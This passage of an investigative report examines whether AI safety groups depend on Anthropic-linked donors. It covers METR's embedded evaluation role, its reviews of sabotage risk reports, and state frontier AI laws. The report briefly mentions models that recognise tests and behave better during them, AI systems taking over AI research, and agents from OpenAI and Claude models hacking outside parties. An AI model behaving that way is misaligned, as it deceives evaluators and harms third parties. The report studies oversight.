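Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer fellows to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

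Politico did not show that any fellow had written a donor's wishes into a bill. Blumenthal's office refused to say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. A Senate committee said its fellow had mostly dealt with a law on computer chips.

Zwetsloot also did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A partial answer came later, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows.

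The Washington Examiner looked for signs of influence on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones. His office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped. Anthropic also wants limits on chip exports, so the donor, the fellow and the lab may all have agreed, but many national security hawks with no connection to any of them wanted limits too.

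### Grants to think tanks and to OpenAI

Politico came closest to linking a grant to a proposal in its reporting on RAND. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing plan to people at the Omidyar Network, a group of organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He added that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations.

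Although the timing looks bad, Open Philanthropy may have funded an institution whose staff already agreed with it, since Politico also described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist. The plan didn't match Anthropic's public position. Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's Sam Altman did favour licences, but Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, which earned no return.

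| Recipient | Grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy | Reply to the charge of influence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million from 2017, over three years | Open Philanthropy: the grant supported safety work and was not an investment |
| CSET | $55 million before its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 | CSET: it has full discretion over its research and recommendations |
| Horizon | $2.9 million to start; $11.8 million in 2023 | Horizon: it takes no policy positions and has many donors |
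| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023; $10 million in May 2023 | RAND: its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings |

Some of these groups could hardly have existed in the same form without one donor, Open Philanthropy. Politico reported that it paid for almost all of CSET, and CSET acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, a few months before the center organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

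The size of the earliest grants is evidence against a profit motive. CSET received two grants totaling $97 million, while Anthropic's entire 2021 round, in which Moskovitz was one of several investors, raised $124 million.

The OpenAI grant gave a donor influence over a lab. Open Philanthropy wanted a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, according to News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*, a French version of a 2023 CNBC interview. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and stayed until 2021. By 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. That September Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Matheny controlled how RAND spent both of its grants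 and had recommended licensing to Congress.

Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said the same of Matheny. If so, neither man would have made money from rules that protected Anthropic from competitors, but cultural capture, as Kwak described it, can happen without payment.

### Moskovitz's shares

In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises Forbes' later reporting on the shares. In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle that Forbes did not name. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that the stake was worth $500 million, and later put it at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company.

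These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and 0.8 per cent of that is $492 million. By November the latest valuation was $183 billion, and 0.8 per cent of that is nearly $1.5 billion. Either Forbes used the valuation at the time of the transfer, or the stake was closer to 0.27 per cent.

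At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, a stake of 0.8 per cent would be worth $7.7 billion and one of 0.27 per cent about $2.6 billion, a difference of about $5.1 billion. The $7.7 billion is almost 16 times what 0.8 per cent was worth 14 months earlier. The real gain must be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic issued new shares in between, which reduced every earlier investor's percentage.

Anthropic's stock-market filing doesn't settle what the groups' funders own. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement, in which a company describes its business and main owners before it sells shares to the public. US rules require the company to name its directors, senior executives and anyone who holds more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put Anthropic's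 market value at about $1.1 trillion the day after trading began on 19 November. At that value, an investor could own about $50 billion in shares without reaching the threshold.

US law forbids a private foundation from returning assets to its founders, so Moskovitz can't profit personally if the shares he has given away rise in price. He has said, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, added that the shares did not go to Coefficient. Outsiders can't check much of this. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, but it groups its private investments together and does not list Anthropic by name.

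The grant budget still depends on Anthropic's share price. If the holding is worth $7.7 billion, a 13 per cent fall would leave the couple with about $1 billion less to give away, which is roughly Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole field of existential risk from AI. Someone who thinks such grants might prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to want a high share price, and may find it easier to admit to that reason than to greed.

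The alleged scheme would have been inefficient at first. A holder of 0.8 per cent gains 80 cents from every $100 that regulation adds to Anthropic's value. To recover $1 billion in grants, regulation would have to make Anthropic $125 billion more valuable, which is twice its entire value in March 2025. After the listing, a rise of little more than a tenth in the company's value would be enough. The financial motive is therefore much stronger now than when the grants began, so a donor's conduct before 2025 is a poor guide to how he will behave now.

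Moskovitz can weaken this tie. With a public market for the Anthropic shares, his foundation can sell them once any restrictions on early investors end and invest the money outside AI. Anthropic may not be his only financial interest in the industry. His fortune came mainly from Facebook, now Meta, which open-source advocates saw as the company most likely to be hurt by the early safety bills.

### Tallinn's stake

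Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. He told the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev that several later rounds had considerably diluted the share owned by his investment firm, Metaplanet (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025). After Anthropic's filing, NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* still described his exact stake as not publicly known, and relayed reports cited by CNBC that he might gain tens of billions of dollars.

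That would require a large holding. The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This implies about 18 billion shares, while Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure of $1.1 trillion implies about 13 billion. The higher figure probably includes staff options and other rights to future shares. At $1.5 trillion, a $20 billion gain would mean that Tallinn owned about 1.3 per cent, nearly as much as one of the founders.

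Even a far smaller stake would matter to the groups he funds. Äripäev estimated his fortune at €474 million in 2024, and 0.1 per cent of Anthropic would now be worth about three times that. Metaplanet is an investment firm, so Tallinn, unlike Moskovitz's foundation, has no legal duty to give the gains away. People familiar with the 2021 investment told CNBC that he had not expected it to be profitable. That is evidence of his motives then, but he now has a great deal to lose if Anthropic's value falls.

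His grants don't follow that interest consistently, since the fund he finances has supported PauseAI US.

### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

The founders and employees of Anthropic may soon be able to give far more than Moskovitz or Tallinn. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the filing that each founder owned about 1.4 per cent of the company. They have promised to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which KSL values at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. The promises are not binding, and the filing describes them as "revocable voluntary expressions of charitable intent", according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

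Together, employees have even more to give. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, found that they held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At the listing price, these were worth nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars. If employees gave 1 per cent of that to safety groups, it would come to almost $2.5 billion, more than twice Weiss-Blatt's total.

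Much of the money will go to other causes or arrive late. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and that global health and animal welfare charities also hope to receive some of them. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the outlet that few technology executives had ever "managed to empty the safe". But the AI safety field is so small compared with these sums that Anthropic money could come to dominate it even if most of the company's donors preferred other causes.

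Anthropic has also set aside shares of its own for a new Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg reports that the fund received 846.8 million shares, which would be worth about $70 billion at the listing price. A grant from this fund to a safety group would be much closer to a payment from Anthropic than an employee's donation is, because the donation reflects one person's judgement.

Some gifts will be hard to trace because they pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities. The donor gets the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, and the public often sees only the charity's name on them. Lichtenberg found that Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into such funds. Amodei no longer owns the shares but still votes them. Horizon has received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds for many of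 the industry's richest people. The public record of that money doesn't show whether the donors worked at a lab.

Daniela Amodei's entry in the filing also includes about 264,500 options and share awards that belong to her spouse, Karnofsky. They are worth about $22 million before the cost of exercising the options, compared with roughly $20 billion for her own stake.

### Public First Action

Anthropic has certainly funded one safety group. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that the group did not use the money to influence federal elections. Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, one non-partisan, one Democratic and one Republican. Because Anthropic's gift could not be used for that purpose, Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. Public First Action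 declined to name them.

The condition restricts Public First Action less than it seems to, because a group with $20 million for research and issue campaigns can spend more of its other income on elections.

Six people gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. The largest named donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counter the industry's political spending and was motivated in particular by the super PAC backed by OpenAI's president and a16z.

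None of this shows that Anthropic chooses Public First Action's positions, but the group would probably risk losing its largest known source of money if it attacked Anthropic.

### Money from other companies

Groups that oppose AI regulation take company money too. Leading the Future, the super PAC that worried Cohen, lists donors including a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections and that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. To be consistent, critics who count Leike's gift as Anthropic money would also have to count Brockman's as OpenAI money.

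The super PAC Leading the Future is more open about its funding than Public First Action, but not fully. It also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that promotes industry-friendly federal rules and doesn't have to name its other donors. Transformer also reports that the search company Perplexity, which is barred from spending on elections as a government contractor, gave the super PAC $100,000 through a separate entity.

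Large technology companies have also funded think tanks for years. Google's published list of organisations it supports has included the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which oppose most business regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which joined Mozilla in urging caution about rules for open models, has taken money from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anyone who dismisses CSET's work because Moskovitz paid for it would also have to dismiss that defence of open models as a favour to Meta. It is fairer to compare groups by how much they depend on one donor. CSET was more exposed to a single donor's influence than a group with a dozen corporate sponsors, although a dozen sponsors from one industry may all want the same thing.

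Labs have also paid for safety research directly. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started a joint fund for outside researchers who test AI models. Tallinn contributed to the fund, which began with a little over $10 million. That was less than RAND alone had received from Open Philanthropy in two months of the same year.

### Gray Swan

A campaigner can also have a financial interest in a law without owning part of a lab. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 in California. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests models for weaknesses and sells tools to protect them. In July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature, critics pointed out that it would create demand for the kind of audits and tests Gray Swan might sell.

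That month, Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares and continue only as an unpaid adviser. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own investments.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest, and he should have dealt with it before the bill's opponents found it. But his interest differed from a lab's, because a company that sells audits gains when strict rules make labs pay for more of them. Gray Swan is therefore poor evidence that safety groups serve the labs. Giving up his shares removed his future profit from the law. It couldn't prove his earlier motives, but he had warned about AI risk before he started the company. He also went further than Moskovitz, whose foundation still gains when Anthropic does.

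### Evidence of direction

Direct evidence of donor control would be a request from the donor or a penalty for ignoring one. A dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, came closer to providing such evidence than anything in the AI safety field. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt had given New America millions of dollars. In 2017 one of its scholars, Barry Lynn, praised a European antitrust fine on Google, and within months New America expelled him and his team. Lynn blamed pressure from Google. New America denied this and said he had not been open with his colleagues.

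Critics of Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have shown that the donors have a motive, which grew with Anthropic's value, and a means of influence through grants, fellowships and board seats. They have not produced a comparable case, such as a grant withdrawn after a group attacked Anthropic. Bank records and share registers can't show whether a donor gave instructions or whether a group held back criticism its main donor would have disliked.

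## METR as evaluator inside Anthropic

Most safety groups judge the labs from outside, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) now has staff with desks at Anthropic. The non-profit studies AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and whether their developers might lose control of them. It measures how long a person would need to do the tasks that agents can complete. METR's *Why donate?* says this time doubled about every seven months for six years.

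METR began as a team in the Alignment Research Center, run by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team, took it out of the centre in 2023 and still runs it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a statement in which METR said that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on them consisted of informal pilots. Confidentiality agreements also limited what METR could tell the public.

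In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the progress of its models. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR who would have "employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents" (quoted by Protos). David Sacks replied that METR was not independent, citing its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

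Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, developed the objection in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views, and asked Congress to investigate. He claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR, which then gives Anthropic favourable reviews, and that the same fortune funds journalism that spreads alarm about AI. Protos reported the claims without checking them. These claims are compatible, because a company might gain from both public fear of AI in general and a clean report on its own models. But the theory requires a significant amount of Moskovitz's money to reach METR.

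### The alleged ties

| Alleged tie | What is known | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Origin in Christiano's research centre | METR started there and left in 2023 | Documented |
| Christiano's role in Anthropic's trust | He was one of the five founding trustees | Documented, but in the past |
| Marriages and shared housing | The Stanford Review cites a marriage, a former house-share and a past romance in its account of METR and Redwood Research | Irrelevant unless the people concerned assess Anthropic |
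| Shared offices | Anthropic has given six METR staff office space | Documented, and part of the plan |
| Free model access | Labs give METR free use of their models | Documented |
| 2022 grant to the parent body | Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for Christiano's centre | Documented, but small and old |
| $71 million of commitments in 2026 | METR announced the total on 14 August | Amount documented; link to Anthropic shares disputed |

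For part of autumn 2023, Christiano headed METR's parent organisation while also helping to oversee Anthropic as a trustee. A document from that September lists him as a trustee, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and METR did not finish separating from his centre until December. The wiki dates his departure from the trust to April 2024, although it could not confirm this from the source it checked.

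Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, is a more important link than the house-share. He was one of Open Philanthropy's leaders when it recommended the 2022 grant, and he later moved to Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of the company's risk reports that METR reviewed, lists him as an author. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy for years, is now on METR's technical staff. These ties don't show that METR went easy on the report, but the circle is small, and a reviewer may find it harder to tell a former colleague that his argument fails.

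METR also shares the labs' view that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. That belief gives METR a reason to look hard for danger, and its donors presumably want it to, but its access depends on companies that would prefer favorable findings.

### METR's money

METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company and cannot take donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. In its conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quotes, METR says it has never been paid for assessments that identify a company. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove.

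The rule on donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She said that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The present rule answers a fair criticism, but it covers employees and not investors. It prevents a junior engineer with a few Anthropic shares from giving METR $100 but allows Jaan Tallinn, who may own billions of dollars' worth, to support it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR received $548,000 through the fund in 2025, of which $428,000 was matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*.

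That sum is less than 1 per cent of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months in 2026. METR names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. The list doesn't mention Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, which counts against Bass. But the list gives no amounts, ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which can pass on a donor's money without naming the donor. METR could settle most of the dispute by publishing each large donor's share. It may not always be free to do so, because its confidentiality levels cover facts about funding and relationships with labs as well as secrets about models, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

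The growth in METR's income doesn't fit the fear, common among the safety movement's internal critics, that donors would withhold money from evaluators who keep their distance from Anthropic. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, then a large sum for the organisation. The new commitments are four times that. They came a month before Amodei's essay, so they can't have been a reward for agreeing to join his plan, though donors may have expected that labs would let METR in.

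Free access is a subsidy from the companies METR evaluates. Labs normally charge for each token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes. METR describes the free tokens it receives as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It has not put a dollar value on them. With $71 million in commitments, METR could presumably buy much of this access if a lab stopped giving it away, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal documents.

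Jobs create another incentive that the donation rule doesn't cover. An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barnes complained that the labs' soaring pay made hiring hard.

### Auditors and bank examiners

SE Gyges argued separately in "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" (September 2026) that METR would fail the independence rules accountants must follow, that it is small, and that Anthropic can shut it out at will.

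In the United States, an audit firm can't own shares in a client or design the financial systems it will later audit. METR meets the standard on shares, as far as anyone has shown, but has more trouble with the ban on reviewing one's own work. It helped develop the idea behind the labs' safety frameworks and has advised developers on them. Anthropic wrote its first sabotage report as practice for duties it might later take on under its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When METR reviews these reports, it is therefore judging a system it helped invent.

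On pay, however, METR is in a better position than auditors, who earn fees from the companies they audit and can lose a client by objecting to its accounts. Anthropic prefers to compare METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect.

| | Auditor of a US listed company | US bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Fees from the company | Public agency, funded partly by charges on banks | Donations, plus free tokens, equipment and office space |
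| Right of access | Contract, backed by laws against misleading auditors | Law | Contract |
| Power to publish | An opinion printed with the accounts | Most findings stay secret; formal orders are public | Its own reports, with limited redactions |
| Power to compel | Can refuse the clean opinion a company needs | Can order changes, impose fines and restrict business | None |

METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but it has far less power to act on what it finds. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR, and none will unless Congress passes one of the draft bills that deal with evaluators. When an auditor resigns, a listed company must explain the departure and find a replacement before it can file its accounts. If METR quit, Anthropic could go on releasing models the next day, and METR could put pressure on it only through publicity.

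The public comparison with bank examiners also drew attention to the size of the team. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and whatever it had no time to read would go unreviewed. This objection would apply even to an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing and called it a pilot. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

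### The terms of October 2026

Protos reported that Anthropic first announced an eight-week agreement with METR in September. A short agreement favours the company because Anthropic can let it lapse without dismissing anyone.

The fuller terms followed on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though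 Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they matter enough. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had seen nothing sensitive.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. The six also may not share what they learn with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents those colleagues from checking the team's reasoning against the evidence.

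Not all of Anthropic's evaluators are free to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity group whose early experiments open-source advocates criticised, is in this tier.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.
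- The top tier adds access like an employee's, and METR is alone in it.

Anthropic sets the qualifications for all three: expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access to understand how a model was trained, and freedom to publish. SecureBio does poorly on the last of these, and biological weapons are among the dangers that safety groups cite most often.

OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If several labs let evaluators in, a lab that shut METR out would look worse, and METR could compare it with the others. At present METR can do only limited work without a closed lab's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* marks just three risk assessments as having had no company involvement, all of them on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen whose weights anyone can download. It labels the assessments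 of Claude and GPT models as partnerships.

### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR reviews them. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and staff interviews. METR got most of its information from Anthropic, and acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

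The next report concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences. It thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but that some points needed more analysis. A machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, lists two disagreements. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model is safe, and the company may have missed some misbehaviour.

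METR objected more seriously in May. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had considered the danger that AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The reviewers had read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, so a lack of information alone does not explain their objection. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review. However, METR's judgment did not in itself reject Anthropic's conclusion, and a company can repair a weak argument without changing its plans.

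In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Two months later METR published a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

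In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the previous six months and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, also notes that the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests. METR had not examined those filters, because its reviews covered sabotage and automated research. The gap shows how much a favourable review of one section can leave out. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points out that Anthropic's trust had the power to ask for an external review of the August report but had not used it when the report came out.

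METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. In a heading, thezvi summarized METR's verdict as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR's list of publications, *Novedades*, contains two other items from between the announcement and 24 November, both about OpenAI. One is a test of OpenAI's monitoring system, and the other analyzes figures it published on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The list includes no separate investigation of an incident at Anthropic and no general assessment of Anthropic's safety practices, though six weeks is a short time to produce either. Employee-level access would be most useful for these two kinds of work.

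### Signs of dependence

If METR were dependent on Anthropic, its findings would vary with the company's interests. METR might accept Anthropic's low risk ratings in review after review because the ratings are right. Criticism of Anthropic's methods wouldn't prove that METR is independent, since a lab can easily tolerate an evaluator that always criticizes its reasoning but agrees that the model is safe.

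METR has published reviews of successive versions of the same Anthropic report, so readers can check whether its criticism softened because Anthropic added evidence or for no stated reason. They can also compare how METR treats different labs. If the funding theory is right, METR should be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI when the evidence is similar. METR spent about three weeks attacking each company's monitoring system and reported new vulnerabilities both times. This counts against the theory, although the two systems and the teams that tested them were not identical.

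METR's record on incidents is less even. It investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and published the results in August. Claude models had also hacked outsiders. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration best explained these incidents, but later walked the letter back, according to thezvi. METR had listed no comparable investigation of them by late November, though its president had discussed patterns across the whole industry in written testimony to the Senate. Access may explain the difference, since METR could study OpenAI's incident closely only with OpenAI's cooperation. But METR now has six people inside Anthropic and a right to publish on incidents, so that explanation will become weaker as time passes.

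Suspicion would be justified if Anthropic renewed METR's access after mild reports and ended it after a harsh one, or if METR never disputed a redaction while other evaluators did. The best evidence of independence would be if METR published a report that rated a risk higher than Anthropic had, did so at a commercially awkward time for the company, and kept its access afterward.

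## Whether the rules favour large companies

Safety laws could protect the labs from competition even if nobody with Anthropic shares had paid for the campaigns for them. Checking whether they would requires reading the bills to see who would bear the cost. Three of the bills below have become law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three follow the same template, so a flaw in California's version is likely to recur in the others.

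### Whom the laws cover

| Bill | Outcome | Training compute | Money threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune; no revenue test | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, no release that poses an unreasonable risk, incident reports within 72 hours |
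| SB 53, California | Signed in 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the full duties | All frontier developers: release reports, and incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: a published safety framework and risk summaries |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of oversight |
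| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also need a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| HB 286, Utah | Failed in March 2026 | Very large training runs | $500 million in yearly revenue for the full duties | Public safety and child protection plans, risk summaries, whistleblower protection |

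The California figures come from the texts of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The other figures, except Utah's revenue threshold, come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Utah's revenue threshold comes from an AI-generated summary that the Better Utah Institute had not yet reviewed. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the Utah bill among those that did not pass.

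Under the three enacted laws, the full duties apply only to a company that passes both thresholds, and its affiliates' revenue counts towards the revenue threshold. The laws place no duties on a start-up that builds its product on someone else's model, or on a software company with billions in sales that trains no large models.

In California, a developer has light duties if its model is large enough to be covered but its revenue is too low for it to count as a large developer. Its release report need only include facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. The developer must also report serious incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state can fine only large developers, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a smaller one.

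SB 1047 based its threshold on the cost of training instead of revenue. A lab that had raised billions from investors but had not yet sold anything would have had the same duties as OpenAI. New York's bill originally had a similar test, a $100 million threshold for computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The revenue test that replaced it is easier on well-funded newcomers, so on this point the later laws protect the established labs less than the earlier bills would have.

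Even SB 1047 would have had little direct effect on most start-ups. The web page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the "vast majority" of them would have few or no new duties. thezvi reached the same conclusion in *Guide to SB 1047* after reading the whole bill. Both sources were campaigning for the bill, but its definitions support their conclusion. Start-ups might still have been affected indirectly if labs raised their prices or a developer decided not to publish an open-weight model.

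California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But they added that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The exemption therefore reflects their judgement of current models, and a start-up can't assume it will last.

The claim that the rules favour large companies is stronger when judged by whether the laws mostly require what the labs already do. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, so complying costs a lab with an existing framework and safety staff relatively little. A challenger has to develop a framework and hire safety staff by the time its revenue reaches $500 million, though it can study its rivals' frameworks, which the law makes public.

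### How a fixed cost could become a moat

Suppose complying with these laws costs every large developer $10 million a year, whatever its revenue. The figure and the three companies are invented.

| Illustrative company | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02 per cent |
| Mid-sized challenger | $600 million | $10 million | 1.67 per cent |
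| Start-up | $100 million | Close to nothing | About 0 per cent |

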